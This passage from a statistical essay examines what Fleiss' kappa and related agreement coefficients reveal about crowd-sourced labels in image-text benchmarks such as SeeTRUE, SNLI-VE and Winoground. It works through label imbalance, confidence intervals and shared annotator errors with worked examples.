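The calculated kappa matches the reported value to two decimal places for three of the four parts. For all four together, it is slightly too high (0.731 against the reported 0.722), likely because the 80% consensus rate is too high. The rates for the four parts, weighted by size, average 79.2%, and rounding could account for a true average of at most 79.7%. Using 79.2% gives a kappa of 0.72. The true consensus rate is therefore probably a little over 79%, with a dissenting vote on about 1,775 pairs.

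DrawBench is harder to interpret because its two published shares, 36.9% and 55.7%, conflict. Taken at face value, the reported kappa of 0.66 favours 36.9%. But 55.7% could also be right, given favourable rounding and a vote share of about 58%. That vote share would occur if pairs with one yes vote outnumbered pairs with two by roughly five to three.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests that 55.7% is correct. Yarom and colleagues tested whether their judges could pick the best of several images for a prompt, and compared the results with random picks. On DrawBench, the random picks got human-labelled quality scores of 66.7 and 59.0 for two versions of Stable Diffusion. If these scores are percentages of matching images, an overall share of 36.9% seems implausible unless the images from Imagen, the other generator, were far worse. On COCO t2i, the random picks scored 68.6 and 71.3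 against a published share of 63.6%, so scores a few points above the overall share seem normal. The 36.9% figure is probably the mistake.

The confusion has little effect on kappa. Moving the yes share, p, from 55.7% to 36.9% changes DrawBench's kappa by only 0.02, because p(1 − p) changes little when p is near one half. The effect would be large if the choice were between 70% and 95%.

### How precise the 0.722 is

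Kappa also varies with which pairs are sampled. Gwet (2020), in *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa*, shows that researchers have been estimating this variation incorrectly for decades. The standard errors in Fleiss' 1971 paper were wrong, and Fleiss and two colleagues replaced them in 1979. But the 1979 formula assumes that the raters agree only by chance. It can be used to test whether there is any agreement beyond chance, which is rarely in doubt, but not to estimate how precise a kappa of 0.7 is. Statistical software such as SPSS implements it anyway, and researchers use it to calculate confidence intervals.

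Gwet tested the 1979 formula in a simulation. He created ratings of 3,500 items by seven raters using five categories, with a true kappa of 0.56, then repeatedly drew samples of 10 to 50 items. The 95% confidence intervals from the 1979 formula contained the true value only 56% to 60% of the time, compared with 93% to 95% for intervals from his replacement formula.

For SeeTRUE, the choice of formula makes almost no difference. With three yes/no votes and a yes share near one half, both formulas give a standard error of about 0.006, which puts the overall kappa between roughly 0.71 and 0.73. The parts are smaller, so their kappas are uncertain by about 0.02 or 0.025 in each direction. COCO-Con's 0.81 is clearly higher than the rest, but the differences between DrawBench (0.66), COCO t2i (0.68) and PickaPic-Con (0.69) are small enough to be mostly chance. Yarom and colleagues say that the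 differences between parts reflect how complex the datasets are. The kappas support this for the gap between COCO-Con and the others, but not for any ranking of the other three.

These intervals treat the pairs as independent, but several of the generated images share a prompt. If one confusing prompt produces several split pairs, the real uncertainty is larger. The intervals also don't account for how the results might change with a different set of workers.

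### What the formula takes for granted

Fleiss' kappa requires the same number of votes on every pair. SeeTRUE has three votes per pair, so it meets this requirement. If a team saved money by asking for a third vote only when the first two differed, its unanimous pairs would have two votes and its split pairs three. The formula would then have no single value for n, the number of votes per pair. Missing votes cause the same problem. The team would have to drop the incomplete pairs or use a coefficient that allows missing votes, such as Krippendorff's alpha.

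The formula also treats workers as interchangeable. It counts how many people said yes, ignores who they were, and calculates chance agreement from the overall share of yes answers. As Gwet points out, Fleiss' kappa for two raters therefore reduces to an older coefficient, Scott's pi, rather than to Cohen's kappa, which uses each rater's own share.

This is a reasonable way to treat an anonymous crowd, but it hides why workers disagree. Suppose half of SeeTRUE's workers followed the strict question and the other half went by resemblance. Kappa would fall, just as it would if all the workers followed one rule a bit carelessly. A team could fix the first problem by rewriting the instructions, while the second might call for better workers. The team would have to look at each worker's votes to tell the two problems apart.

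If three prolific people cast most of the votes, kappa mainly measures agreement among those three. Yarom and colleagues don't give the number of workers who took part. Gwet (2018), in *An Evaluation of the Impact of Design on the Analysis*, complains that researchers often calculate agreement without considering the study's design, so their interpretation of the coefficient is incomplete and sometimes misleading.

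Finally, Fleiss' kappa treats categories as unordered. This doesn't matter for yes/no labels, but on a scale like the 1-to-4 ratings that experts gave Flickr8k captions, it would count a 3 against a 4 as just as much of a disagreement as a 1 against a 4. Luo and colleagues had people both pass or fail their drawings and score them for faithfulness out of five. The pass/fail answers had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.637. For the scores, they instead used the intraclass correlation, which counts close scores as smaller disagreements, and got 0.711.

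## How label balance and the choice of coefficient move the number

Yes and no labels are almost equally common among the SeeTRUE pairs that workers judged, and the kappa would be much lower if they weren't. With three workers per pair, an 80% consensus rate can give a kappa anywhere from 0.73 to slightly below zero, depending on the share of yes votes.

| Yes share | Unanimity from guessing | Fleiss' kappa at 80% unanimity | If one worker rejects a pair, how often a second does too |
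|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 0.73 | 87% |
| 60% | 28% | 0.72 | 83% |
| 70% | 37% | 0.68 | 78% |
| 80% | 52% | 0.58 | 67% |
| 90% | 73% | 0.26 | 33% |
| 93.3% | 81% | −0.07 | 0% |

The share of yes votes can't exceed 93.3% here, because a fifth of the pairs are split and each split pair has at least one no vote.

If the split rate stays at 20%, kappa hardly changes as the share of yes votes rises from 50% to 70%, then falls sharply. Guessers would split on 75% of pairs if yes and no votes were evenly balanced, but on only 27% if 90% of votes were yes, and a split rate of 20% is not much better than that.

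Raters can agree on nearly everything and still get a low kappa. Xie (2013) cites critics of kappa as far back as 1979, but credits two 1990 papers by Feinstein and Cicchetti, who called this a paradox, with making the problem well known.

### Where the no votes go

Suppose three workers vote on whether each of 100 image-text pairs matches. All three agree on 80 pairs, and half of the 300 votes are no. The 20 split pairs account for about 30 of the 150 no votes, and the other 120 come from about 40 pairs that all three workers rejected. The benchmark therefore has about 40 clear mismatches, 40 clear matches and 20 doubtful pairs.

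If 90% of the votes are yes, there are only 30 no votes. The split pairs account for at least 20 of them, leaving enough for at most three pairs that everybody rejected. So the benchmark has about 80 clear matches, 20 doubtful cases and almost no clear mismatches. It therefore offers very little for testing whether an automatic judge can spot a bad image, even though the consensus rate is the same.

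### Better generators mean more yes votes

Label imbalance was mostly a minor issue for SeeTRUE, because workers rejected about 40% of the images that its early generators made from DrawBench prompts and COCO captions. Newer generators make fewer mistakes. In *UniGenBench++* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), five annotators per case judged whether an image met one requirement of its prompt. By majority vote, images from SDXL, an older generator, met 61% of the requirements, and images from GPT-4o-1.5 met 94%. The average over ten generators was 83%.

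The five UniGenBench++ annotators had a pairwise agreement of 0.91 and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.74, compared with 0.87 and 0.72 for SeeTRUE. They disagreed about a third less often, on 9% of comparisons instead of 13%, but their kappa was almost the same. Label balance explains most of this. An agreement of 0.91 gives a kappa of 0.74 only if between 75% and 80% of the votes were yes. With an even balance, the same agreement would give a kappa of 0.82.

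The effect is stronger in a study of a single good generator. If annotators disagreed on 9% of comparisons for every generator, their kappa would be about 0.81 on the SDXL images and 0.18 on the GPT-4o-1.5 images. The real drop would probably be smaller, because better images have fewer flaws to disagree about. But a researcher who repeats an old labelling study on new images, with equally careful workers, should still expect a lower kappa.

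Researchers can also raise kappa with the same workers by choosing which pairs go into the agreement study. In COCO-Con, for example, 47% of the pairs are mismatches because the dataset includes contradicting captions. This is a sensible way to build a test, but it also brings the labels close to the balance at which kappa is highest.

### Five ways to correct for chance

The common alternatives to Fleiss' kappa all keep its form, (A − C) / (1 − C). If every image-text pair has all its votes, they also share the same observed agreement, A, and differ only in how they calculate chance agreement, C.

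| Coefficient | How C works for yes/no votes | Value at 80% unanimity and 90% yes |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | two workers vote at random, each with their own yes share | 0.26 if their yes shares are equal |
| Scott's pi, Fleiss' kappa | everyone votes at random with the overall yes share | 0.26 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | same as Fleiss, with a correction for small samples | 0.26 |
| Bennett's S | always one half | 0.73 |
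| Gwet's AC1 | 2p(1 − p), where p is the yes share | 0.84 |

Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi compare two raters, and they differ only if the raters accept pairs at different rates. Suppose one worker accepts 90% of pairs, another accepts 50%, and they agree on 60%. Cohen's chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5, so kappa is 0.2. Scott's pi uses the average acceptance rate, 70%, for both workers. Its chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, so pi is 0.05.

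Now suppose that both workers accept 70% of pairs and still agree on 60%. Cohen's kappa falls to 0.05, a quarter of its earlier value, even though the workers agree just as often and are now more alike in how strict they are. This is the second paradox that Feinstein and Cicchetti described. Scott's pi is 0.05 in both cases. The issue seldom comes up in crowd work, because the three workers change from pair to pair and there is no fixed "second worker" whose yes share could be measured.

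**Krippendorff's alpha** starts from disagreement. It divides the observed disagreement by the disagreement expected by chance and subtracts the result from one. For complete yes/no votes, the only difference from Fleiss' kappa is that it doesn't allow the same vote to be drawn twice when calculating chance. The ten pairs from the worked example have 18 yes votes and 12 no votes. If somebody draws one vote and then another from the remaining 29, the two differ with probability (2 × 18 × 12) / (30 × 29) = 0.497. The observed disagreement is 0.133, so

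alpha = 1 − 0.133 / 0.497 = 0.73

against a Fleiss' kappa of 0.722. With SeeTRUE's 25,581 votes, the difference would be about 0.00001. Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, compared the two coefficients in 81 simulated set-ups and found that the true values differed only in the fourth or fifth decimal place.

Alpha is much more accurate than Fleiss' kappa when votes are missing. Zapf and colleagues deleted half of the ratings at random in three of their set-ups. Alpha stayed within 1% of the true value, while Fleiss' kappa, calculated only from items with no missing ratings, was off by about 25%.

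**Bennett's S**, also called the G-index or a prevalence-adjusted kappa, sets chance agreement to one divided by the number of possible answers. For yes/no votes, S is therefore 2A − 1, where A is the observed agreement between pairs of workers. If three workers vote unanimously on 80% of items, S is 0.73 whatever the share of yes votes. The weakness of S is that it depends on the number of answers offered, including any that nobody chooses. Adding a "cannot tell" button that no worker clicks raises S from 0.73 to 0.80, even though the votes are identical.

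**Gwet's AC1** is based on a model of guessing. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) assumes that, for each rating, a rater is either sure and always correct, or guesses by flipping a fair coin. Two raters can agree by chance only when at least one of them guesses, and they then agree half the time, so chance agreement is half the probability that at least one of them guesses.

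The probability that a rating is random can't be observed, so Gwet approximates it as 4p(1 − p), where p is the share of yes votes. This is one if the votes are evenly balanced and close to zero if almost all of them are the same. Random ratings on a yes/no question agree half the time, so chance agreement is half of this, or 2p(1 − p). At 90% yes, chance agreement is 0.18. With observed agreement of 0.867, AC1 is (0.867 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.84.

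The approximation is strange when true and false labels are evenly balanced, because it implies that somebody guessed on every pair. A benchmark can be balanced because its designers wrote a false caption for every true one. That balance is not evidence of whether the workers guessed.

For yes/no votes, the chance terms of AC1 and Fleiss' kappa always add up to one. When the votes are evenly balanced, the two terms are equal, and kappa, S and AC1 have the same value. As the votes become lopsided, kappa's chance term grows and AC1's shrinks, so for the same observed agreement, kappa falls and AC1 rises.

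### Whether the low number is right

Gwet argues that kappa gives wrong values for lopsided data because it assumes that any rating might have been a guess. In his example, two raters check 125 people for a trait. They agree that 118 people have it and disagree about the other seven, so their agreement is 94.4%. Scott's pi is −0.03, while S is 0.89 and AC1 is 0.94, which Gwet thinks is much closer to what anyone would expect from these data.

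I don't think this example should change anyone's view much. One rater judged that two people lacked the trait, and the other judged that five others did. The raters might be excellent and have slipped a few times, or they might be unable to recognize someone without the trait. We can't tell which from these data, because the raters never agreed on a negative.

His simulation is better evidence. Two raters classified cases of which 95% were positive, each guessing on 5% of the cases and getting the rest right. Scott's pi and Cohen's kappa were about a third below the true reliability, and around 60% below it when one rater guessed on 20% of cases. AC1 was never more than about 2% off, and S was between 4% and 12% too low.

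Such workers each give the wrong answer 2.5% of the time, so any two agree on about 95% of image-text pairs, whatever the balance of matches and mismatches. Their Fleiss' kappa would be 0.90 if matches and mismatches were equally common, but 0.64 if 95% of the pairs matched.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, point out that Gwet took his definition of true reliability from the same model he used to derive AC1, so it isn't surprising that AC1 comes closest to it. They also show that AC1 can be high when raters agree as little as possible given how often each says yes. If two raters each say yes to 90% of cases, they can disagree on at most 20%. At that minimum of 80% agreement, kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76.

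AC1 can also be high when workers' ratings are unrelated. If each worker clicks yes on a random 95% of pairs, kappa is zero, but S is 0.81 and AC1 is 0.90. Gwet's model doesn't cover these workers because it assumes that guessers choose yes or no with equal probability. But when nearly every pair matches, a crowd worker in a hurry has an obvious reason to click yes every time. For paid labelling on mostly good images, I think kappa's model of guessing is more realistic.

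The two sides are partly measuring different things. Consider 1,000 pairs, of which 950 match, and one of the careful workers who is wrong 2.5% of the time. The worker correctly rejects about 49 of the 50 mismatches and wrongly rejects about 24 of the matches, so about a third of the worker's no votes are mistakes. With 500 matches and 500 mismatches, only 2.5% of the no votes would be mistakes. Gwet is right that the worker is just as good in both cases, but kappa should still be lower in the lopsided one because the no votes are less trustworthy there. Kappa describes a set of votes on a particular set of pairs, so it is a poor way to grade the people who cast them.

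Gwet's argument also needs workers to be equally accurate on matches and mismatches, as he states. This is doubtful for image-text match, where the typical error is to overlook a wrong detail. Suppose workers correctly accept 98% of matching pairs but reject only 70% of mismatched ones:

| Share of pairs that match | Pairwise agreement | Fleiss' kappa | Bennett's S | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
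| 50% | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| 90% | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

These workers miss 30% of mismatches in both rows. Kappa barely changes, while S and AC1 rise from mediocre to excellent because there are fewer mismatches to miss. A team that switched to S or AC1 as its generators improved could report rising agreement even if its workers got no better at spotting mismatches.

Simulations haven't settled this, because the result depends on the kind of worker simulated. Zapf and colleagues left lopsided categories out of their simulations. They expected Fleiss' kappa and alpha to behave the same way with such categories, and the formulas support this. They also note that Krippendorff attributes the paradoxes to a misunderstanding of what observed and expected agreement mean.

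Much of the practical harm comes from the words people attach to the numbers. For the same votes, kappa is 0.26 and AC1 is 0.84, which a popular scale by Landis and Koch labels "fair" and "almost perfect". Landis and Koch made the scale for kappa, but *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), a study of psychiatric diagnoses that Gwet co-authored, applied it to AC1, and many others followed. Vach and Gerke want researchers to stop applying the scale to AC1, though they leave open whether AC1 could be useful with a scale of its own.

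The dispute over coefficients matters much less if a benchmark publishes how many pairs got three, two, one and no yes votes. Readers can use those four counts to calculate every coefficient in this section except Cohen's kappa, and to see how often a second worker confirmed a rejection. With three workers, the yes share and the consensus rate are nearly as good. A coefficient alone is not enough, especially if researchers picked it after seeing the results.

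### How many pairs a kappa needs

Even if everybody agreed on the coefficient, a small study would only pin it down roughly. Near an even balance, with three votes per pair, the standard error is simple to derive. Kappa is one minus the share of split pairs divided by 0.75. If 20% of N pairs are split, the standard error of that share is √(0.2 × 0.8) / √N, or 0.4 / √N. Dividing by 0.75 gives

standard error ≈ 0.53 / √N

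The usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction.

| Pairs | Standard error | 95% interval around 0.73 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.053 | 0.63 to 0.84 |
| 600 | 0.022 | 0.69 to 0.78 |
| 2,000 | 0.012 | 0.71 to 0.76 |

A study that checks agreement on 100 pairs can't distinguish a kappa of 0.65 from one of 0.8. Luo and colleagues' pass/fail kappa of 0.637 is based on 240 drawings, so its margin of error is roughly 0.09 either way.

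Kappa is more uncertain when the votes are lopsided, because a few no votes determine the result. At 90% yes and 80% unanimity, the formula that Gwet recommends for the variance of Fleiss' kappa gives a standard error of about 1.0 to 1.4 divided by √N, if at least three quarters of the split pairs have two yes votes. With 100 pairs, the interval around a kappa of 0.26 would run from about zero to about 0.5. A researcher with a low kappa on mostly matching images may have too few pairs to tell whether the workers agree more often than they would by chance.

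For anything more complicated than the even case, the easiest way to get a confidence interval is the bootstrap. A computer draws N pairs at random from the N pairs in the study, with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the votes on each drawn pair together, calculates kappa, and repeats this at least 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Zapf and colleagues found that these intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time for both Fleiss' kappa and alpha, although they did a little worse with three raters than with five or ten. Intervals from the 1979 formula did much worse.

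The method used to calculate a confidence interval can visibly change its width. Zapf and colleagues had four pathologists rate 50 breast cancer biopsies. For one hormone receptor measure, Fleiss' kappa was 0.88, with an interval of 0.76 to 0.99 from the 1979 formula and 0.65 to 1.00 from the bootstrap. Krippendorff's bootstrap procedure for alpha doesn't keep each case's ratings together. When Zapf and colleagues tried it with 100 cases, its 95% intervals typically contained the true value only about 60% of the time.

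Bootstrapping individual pairs understates the standard error if several images share a prompt and disagreement depends on the prompt. Suppose a study has 100 prompts with ten images each. If disagreement had nothing to do with the prompt, the standard error over the 1,000 pairs would be 0.017. If workers split on all ten images for a vague prompt and on none for a clear one, the study would effectively have only 100 independent cases, and the standard error would be 0.053. The true standard error is somewhere in between, but a bootstrap over pairs would give about 0.017 regardless.

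The fix is to draw whole prompts and keep all of each prompt's images. Wang and colleagues did this 10,000 times to get intervals for how well an automatic judge matched their annotators. They give no interval for the annotators' kappa of 0.74.

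## What a kappa of about 0.7 does and does not establish

In 1977, the statisticians Landis and Koch classed a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 as "substantial" agreement. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, allowed only tentative conclusions from data with an alpha between 0.667 and 0.8. SeeTRUE's kappa of 0.722 is substantial on Landis and Koch's scale. Its alpha is practically the same, so by Krippendorff's standard its labels support only tentative conclusions.

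### Where the two scales come from

Landis and Koch's main example of how to analyse agreement between observers was two neurologists who had judged how likely the same patients were to have multiple sclerosis. To name the kappas in that example consistently, they divided the range from zero to one into five equal steps: slight, fair, moderate, substantial and almost perfect. They admitted that the cuts were arbitrary and gave no evidence that "substantial" agreement is good enough for any particular purpose.

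Krippendorff's thresholds come from content analysis, in which trained readers sort newspaper articles, broadcasts and similar material into categories. They are conventions too, but he tied the choice between a strict and a loose threshold to the harm a wrong conclusion could do. If a finding could affect somebody's life, as in a court case, he wanted a standard well above 0.8.

By that reasoning, whether a kappa of 0.722 is enough depends on how the labels are used. Much worse labels than these could show that one generator follows 90% of its prompts and another 50%, but ranking two automatic judges that differ by a point or two requires much better labels.

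Most researchers just describe their kappa with an adjective. For example, *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, the text dataset from which SNLI-VE takes its sentences and labels. Bowman and colleagues report an overall Fleiss' kappa of 0.70 and call the agreement "extremely high".

Neither scale takes into account how many people voted on each item. Kappa measures how well one vote predicts another, but benchmark users get a label based on several votes.

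### What 0.7 does show

The workers were unanimous on 80% of the 8,527 pairs. Random voting could not produce that much agreement, so they were responding to something they all perceived in much the same way.

The workers probably agree because they are judging whether the image matches the text, but kappa can't confirm this. If every worker accepted short texts and rejected long ones without looking at the images, kappa would be 1.

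Three votes together are also more reliable than one. The Spearman-Brown formula, which psychologists use to predict how much more consistent a test becomes when it gets longer, gives the reliability of the average of k votes from the reliability r of a single vote:

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For yes/no votes, Fleiss' kappa can be used as r. The calculations below assume 80% unanimity and equal numbers of yes and no votes, which gives a kappa of 0.73. An uneven split would give a lower kappa for the same unanimity. The average of three votes then has a reliability of 2.2 / 2.47, or 0.89, and the average of five has 0.93. If three new people voted on every pair, the correlation between the old and new averages should be about 0.89.

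The formula works because averaging reduces only one of the two sources of variance in the votes. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, a single vote has a variance of 0.25. With a kappa of 0.73, about 0.183 of this comes from differences between pairs, since nearly everyone accepts some pairs and nearly everyone rejects others. The other 0.067 comes from which worker voted. Averaging three votes does not change the 0.183 but cuts the 0.067 to 0.022, so the share of variance due to differences between pairs rises from 73% to 89%.

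But SeeTRUE's users get the majority label instead of the average. How reproducible that label is depends on why the workers disagreed, which kappa doesn't measure.

### Three crowds with the same kappa

Very different crowds could produce 80% unanimity and a kappa of 0.73.

Suppose every pair has a clear answer, and every worker gets each pair right 92.8% of the time. The mistakes are slips, such as a misread word or a misplaced click. A majority label is wrong only if at least two of the three workers slip on the same pair, which happens 1.5% of the time. If three new workers labelled everything again, 3% of the majority labels would change.

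Now suppose that workers always label 73% of pairs correctly and guess by coin flip on the other 27%. All three workers again agree on 80% of pairs. The majority of three coin flips is as random as one flip, so relabelling would change half of the labels on the guessed pairs, or 13% of all labels. If the guessed pairs have correct answers, 13% of all labels are also wrong. In this crowd, kappa equals the share of pairs on which nobody guesses, and the majority label is no more reproducible than a single vote.

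A third crowd makes occasional slips like the first one, but its workers also all overlook a wrong detail in 10% of pairs, such as a zebra on the wrong side of a fire hydrant. Apart from the odd slip, they all accept these pairs. The votes look just like those of a crowd with no shared misreading, but about 11% of the majority labels are wrong. Relabelling would change only 3% of all the majority labels, because new workers would overlook the same details. The unanimity and the kappa would be the same if the workers shared a misreading on 1% of pairs or on 30%.

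| | Occasional slips | Guessing on 27% of pairs | Slips, plus a shared misreading on 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous pairs | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Majority labels that are wrong | 1.5% | 13% | 11% |
| Majority labels that new workers would change | 3% | 13% | 3% |
| Three-to-two splits with five workers | 4% | 17% | 4% |

The crowds that only slip or only guess are the two extremes for workers who vote independently. Any mixture of easy and hard pairs with the same unanimity gives between 1.5% and 13% wrong labels, as long as workers do no worse than a coin flip on each pair. For SeeTRUE's 8,527 crowd-labelled pairs, that is about 125 to 1,140 wrong labels. Misreadings that workers share would add to these errors, and the votes give no upper limit on how many there are.

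### Telling slips from guesses

Three votes per pair aren't enough to tell slips from guesses, even if a benchmark publishes how many pairs got each number of yes votes. In both crowds, 40% of pairs get three yes votes, 10% get two, 10% get one and 40% get none.

Five votes per pair can distinguish these two crowds. Workers who each make mistakes 7% of the time rarely make them on the same pair, so only 4% of pairs split three to two. If the workers instead guess on 27% of pairs, 17% of all pairs split three to two, because five random guesses usually split that way. Two extra votes on each of 100 randomly chosen pairs would usually be enough to tell the crowds apart, and would cost less than $20 at SeeTRUE's rates.

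Asking one new worker about some of the pairs that have already split two to one costs even less. The new worker would side with the majority 87% of the time if slips caused the splits, and half the time if guesses did. About thirty such votes would often be enough to tell which.

The published numbers rule out guessing as the only cause of split votes on COCO-Con, one part of SeeTRUE. Workers were unanimous on 86% of pairs, so if guesses caused all the splits, they must have guessed on about 19% of pairs. A coin-flip label differs from any other label half of the time, including the machine-made labels that Yarom and colleagues started with. The human and machine labels should then have differed on at least 9% of pairs, but they differed on only 6%, so some of the splits must have been slips. On PickaPic-Con the same calculation gives at least 15%, and the actual figure was 23%, so guessing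 could still explain all the splits there.

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on photos. Five people labeled each of 225 sentences as entailed, neutral or contradicted, given a photo. The table compares their votes with those expected, at the same rate of unanimity, if all disagreement came from slips or if all of it came from guesses between two of the three labels.

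| | All five agree | One dissents | More divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual votes | 41% | 30% | 29% |
| Slips only | 41% | 40% | 19% |
| Guesses only | 41% | 20% | 39% |

The actual votes are almost exactly halfway between the two. SeeTRUE's workers probably also did some of both, though these sentences were harder than most of SeeTRUE's pairs. Riedler and colleagues chose only sentences that SNLI labels as neutral, the type most likely to be affected when a photo replaces the caption.

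"Guessing" may also be the wrong word for what people do on divided pairs. Riedler and colleagues asked everyone to rate their confidence from 1 to 6. The average for photos was 5.4 when all five people agreed and still 4.8 when they split three to two. Many of the people who disagreed had read the sentence differently and were fairly sure of their reading. This affects the labels in the same way as guessing. If half of all workers count a slightly untidy queue as a queue and the other half don't, the majority label depends on which three people happen to vote.

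### SNLI-VE: reliable answers to a different question

SNLI-VE shows how labels can be wrong even when the people who made them agreed. Bowman and colleagues gave workers the caption of a photo and asked them to write one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. They told the workers, "We will not show you the photo." For about 57,000 of the pairs, four more workers each picked a label, again from the text alone. Counting the original writer's label, at least three of the five labels matched for 98% of these pairs, and all five matched for 58%.

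SNLI-VE then replaced the captions with the photos and kept the labels. *e-ViL* (Kayser, Camburu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a label that became wrong as a result. The caption was "A man and woman getting married", and the sentence to judge was "A man and woman inside a church." "Neutral" was the right answer for anyone who saw only the caption, because the wedding could have been in a church or elsewhere. But the photo shows an outdoor wedding, so the sentence is false.

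Several teams have measured how often this happens:

| Who checked | What they checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vu and colleagues | 171 random neutral pairs | about 31% wrong |
| Do and colleagues | 150 random neutral pairs | 30.6% wrong |
| Kayser and colleagues | neutral pairs in a sample of 535 pairs | 38.6% wrong |
| Kayser and colleagues | all neutral validation and test pairs, with three new workers each | 39% changed |

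Vu, Greco and colleagues (2018) made the earliest of these estimates in *Grounded Textual Entailment* and found errors in fewer than 1% of entailed and contradicted pairs. A third of SNLI-VE's pairs are neutral, so 10% to 13% of all its three-way labels are wrong.

The kappa of 0.70 fairly describes how well people agreed about the captions. The workers made no mistake, since they answered the question that Bowman and colleagues asked. But for anyone who uses the labels with photos, the result is the same as if every worker had shared a misreading, and no number of extra votes on the captions would have exposed the problem.

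Riedler and colleagues tested this by having the same five people judge each of 225 sentences, first with the caption and then with the photo. All five agreed on 105 sentences when they saw the caption, but for 27 of those, all five agreed on a different label when they saw the photo. Any agreement statistic for those 27 sentences would be perfect both times, even though the caption label was wrong for the photo. The majority label changed for 51% of the 225 sentences. That figure doesn't estimate the rate for SNLI-VE as a whole, because they deliberately picked many sentences whose label had changed when earlier workers saw the photo.

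Seeing the photo also didn't make people agree more. Disagreement fell for 63 sentences and rose for 85. People can tell from a photo whether a wedding was outdoors, but a photo also gives them new things to interpret, such as whether a face looks sad.

Relabelling reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. Do and colleagues hid a question with a known answer in every batch of ten pairs, but when they checked 150 of the relabelled pairs themselves, they disagreed with 18 of the new labels (12%). They attributed 12 of these disagreements to ambiguous pairs and 6 to worker mistakes. The researchers' own judgement is also an imperfect standard, since they had often disagreed with each other about ambiguous pairs.

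### Winoground: ten workers against the label

Four experts created the 400 examples in *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022). They wrote the captions and decided the labels, and crowd workers only tested those labels. Each of an example's two captions is supposed to match a different one of its two images, so every example yields two matches and two mismatches.

At least ten Mechanical Turk workers then looked at each of the 1,600 pairs on its own and answered the question "Does the caption match the image?" Thrush and colleagues scored each pair by the share of workers who said yes. On 14.5% of the examples, these scores did not put all four pairs in the order the experts intended.

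In one example, two images show a child looking at people. In the first, the child looks through a magnifying glass, and the image is captioned "the kid looks at them with the magnifying glass". In the second, the child holds the glass at their side, and the caption is "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them". All ten workers accepted the second caption for both images. Thrush and colleagues think the workers missed a slight preference that their expert linguists agreed on. They expect human scores would be much higher if people saw both images and both captions together, or if many more people voted.

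The ten workers were right by SeeTRUE's definition, though. The child has a magnifying glass and looks at the people in both images, so every detail of the caption is correct in both. SeeTRUE uses the experts' labels, so it counts one of these pairs as a mismatch. An automatic judge that agrees with all ten workers on that pair is marked wrong.

In *Why is Winoground Hard?*, Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022) checked how common such problems are. One of them went through all 400 examples and came up with six tags for things that make an example unusually easy or hard. The others then checked the tags and discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus. They tagged 46 examples as ambiguous because at least one caption, taken on its own, describes both images correctly or neither quite correctly. They point out that even a perfect respondent who saw the image-caption pairs one at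 a time could score zero on some of these.

Every such caption produces one wrong label by SeeTRUE's definition. If it fits both images, the pair labeled a mismatch is really a match. If it fits neither, the pair labeled a match is really a mismatch. So 46 to 92 of Winoground's 1,600 labels (3% to 6%) are wrong for a benchmark in which each pair is judged separately. The same labels are fine for the original task, in which a judge only has to score the right pairing higher than the wrong one.

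Another 38 examples are tagged as visually difficult because a detail that decides the answer is small, blurry or in the background. Three examples have both tags, so 81 of the 400, about a fifth, are ambiguous or hard to see. Diwan and colleagues chose the tags by discussion and give no agreement figure, so somebody else might tag a few examples differently.

### Whether high agreement is a sufficient check

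Yarom and colleagues cite their high agreement in response to the problem of doubtful pairs. This is partly right, because the workers would have split more often if many pairs had no clear answer. The workers were unanimous on 80% of pairs, so they can't have been choosing labels by coin flip on more than about 27% of them.

But 27% is a lot of pairs, and agreement is evidence only against mistakes that workers make independently. Workers see the same picture, sentence and instructions, so they often make the same mistakes. Suppose that a text mentions five candles, the image shows six, and each worker has a 70% chance of not noticing. Adding workers makes the label for this pair more reproducible but also more likely to be wrong, with an error rate of 70% for one worker, 78% for a majority of three and 84% for a majority of five.

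Checking for shared mistakes requires a different kind of evidence from more crowd votes. COCO-Con's machine-made labels provide one such check. For the other crowd-labelled parts, researchers could carefully re-examine a random sample of pairs, as several teams did for SNLI-VE. The sample has to include unanimous pairs, because shared mistakes end up there. If the researchers found no errors in 150 unanimous pairs, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 2% of all unanimous labels were wrong.

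### Whether kappa is worthless

Kappa is worth reporting even though the same value can come from almost perfect labels or very bad ones, as the three crowds show. It puts no limit on mistakes that workers share, but it does limit how many majority labels independent mistakes can make wrong. The table shows the possible range of wrong majority labels for three workers and an even balance of yes and no, if slips or guesses are the only problem.

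| Fleiss' kappa | Unanimous pairs | Wrong labels if workers only slip | Wrong labels if workers only guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 6% | 25% |
| 0.6 | 70% | 3.5% | 20% |
| 0.7 | 77.5% | 2% | 15% |
| 0.8 | 85% | 0.8% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 92.5% | 0.2% | 5% |

The last column is (1 − kappa)/2. For lopsided labels, the formula to use instead is two thirds of the share of split pairs, which gives the same upper limit and works at any balance.

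A low kappa is therefore more informative than a high one. At a kappa of 0.5, at least 6% of the labels are wrong, so a benchmark that uses them can't support claims about differences of one or two points. At 0.9, independent mistakes are rare, and the main remaining risk is that the annotators all make the same mistakes.

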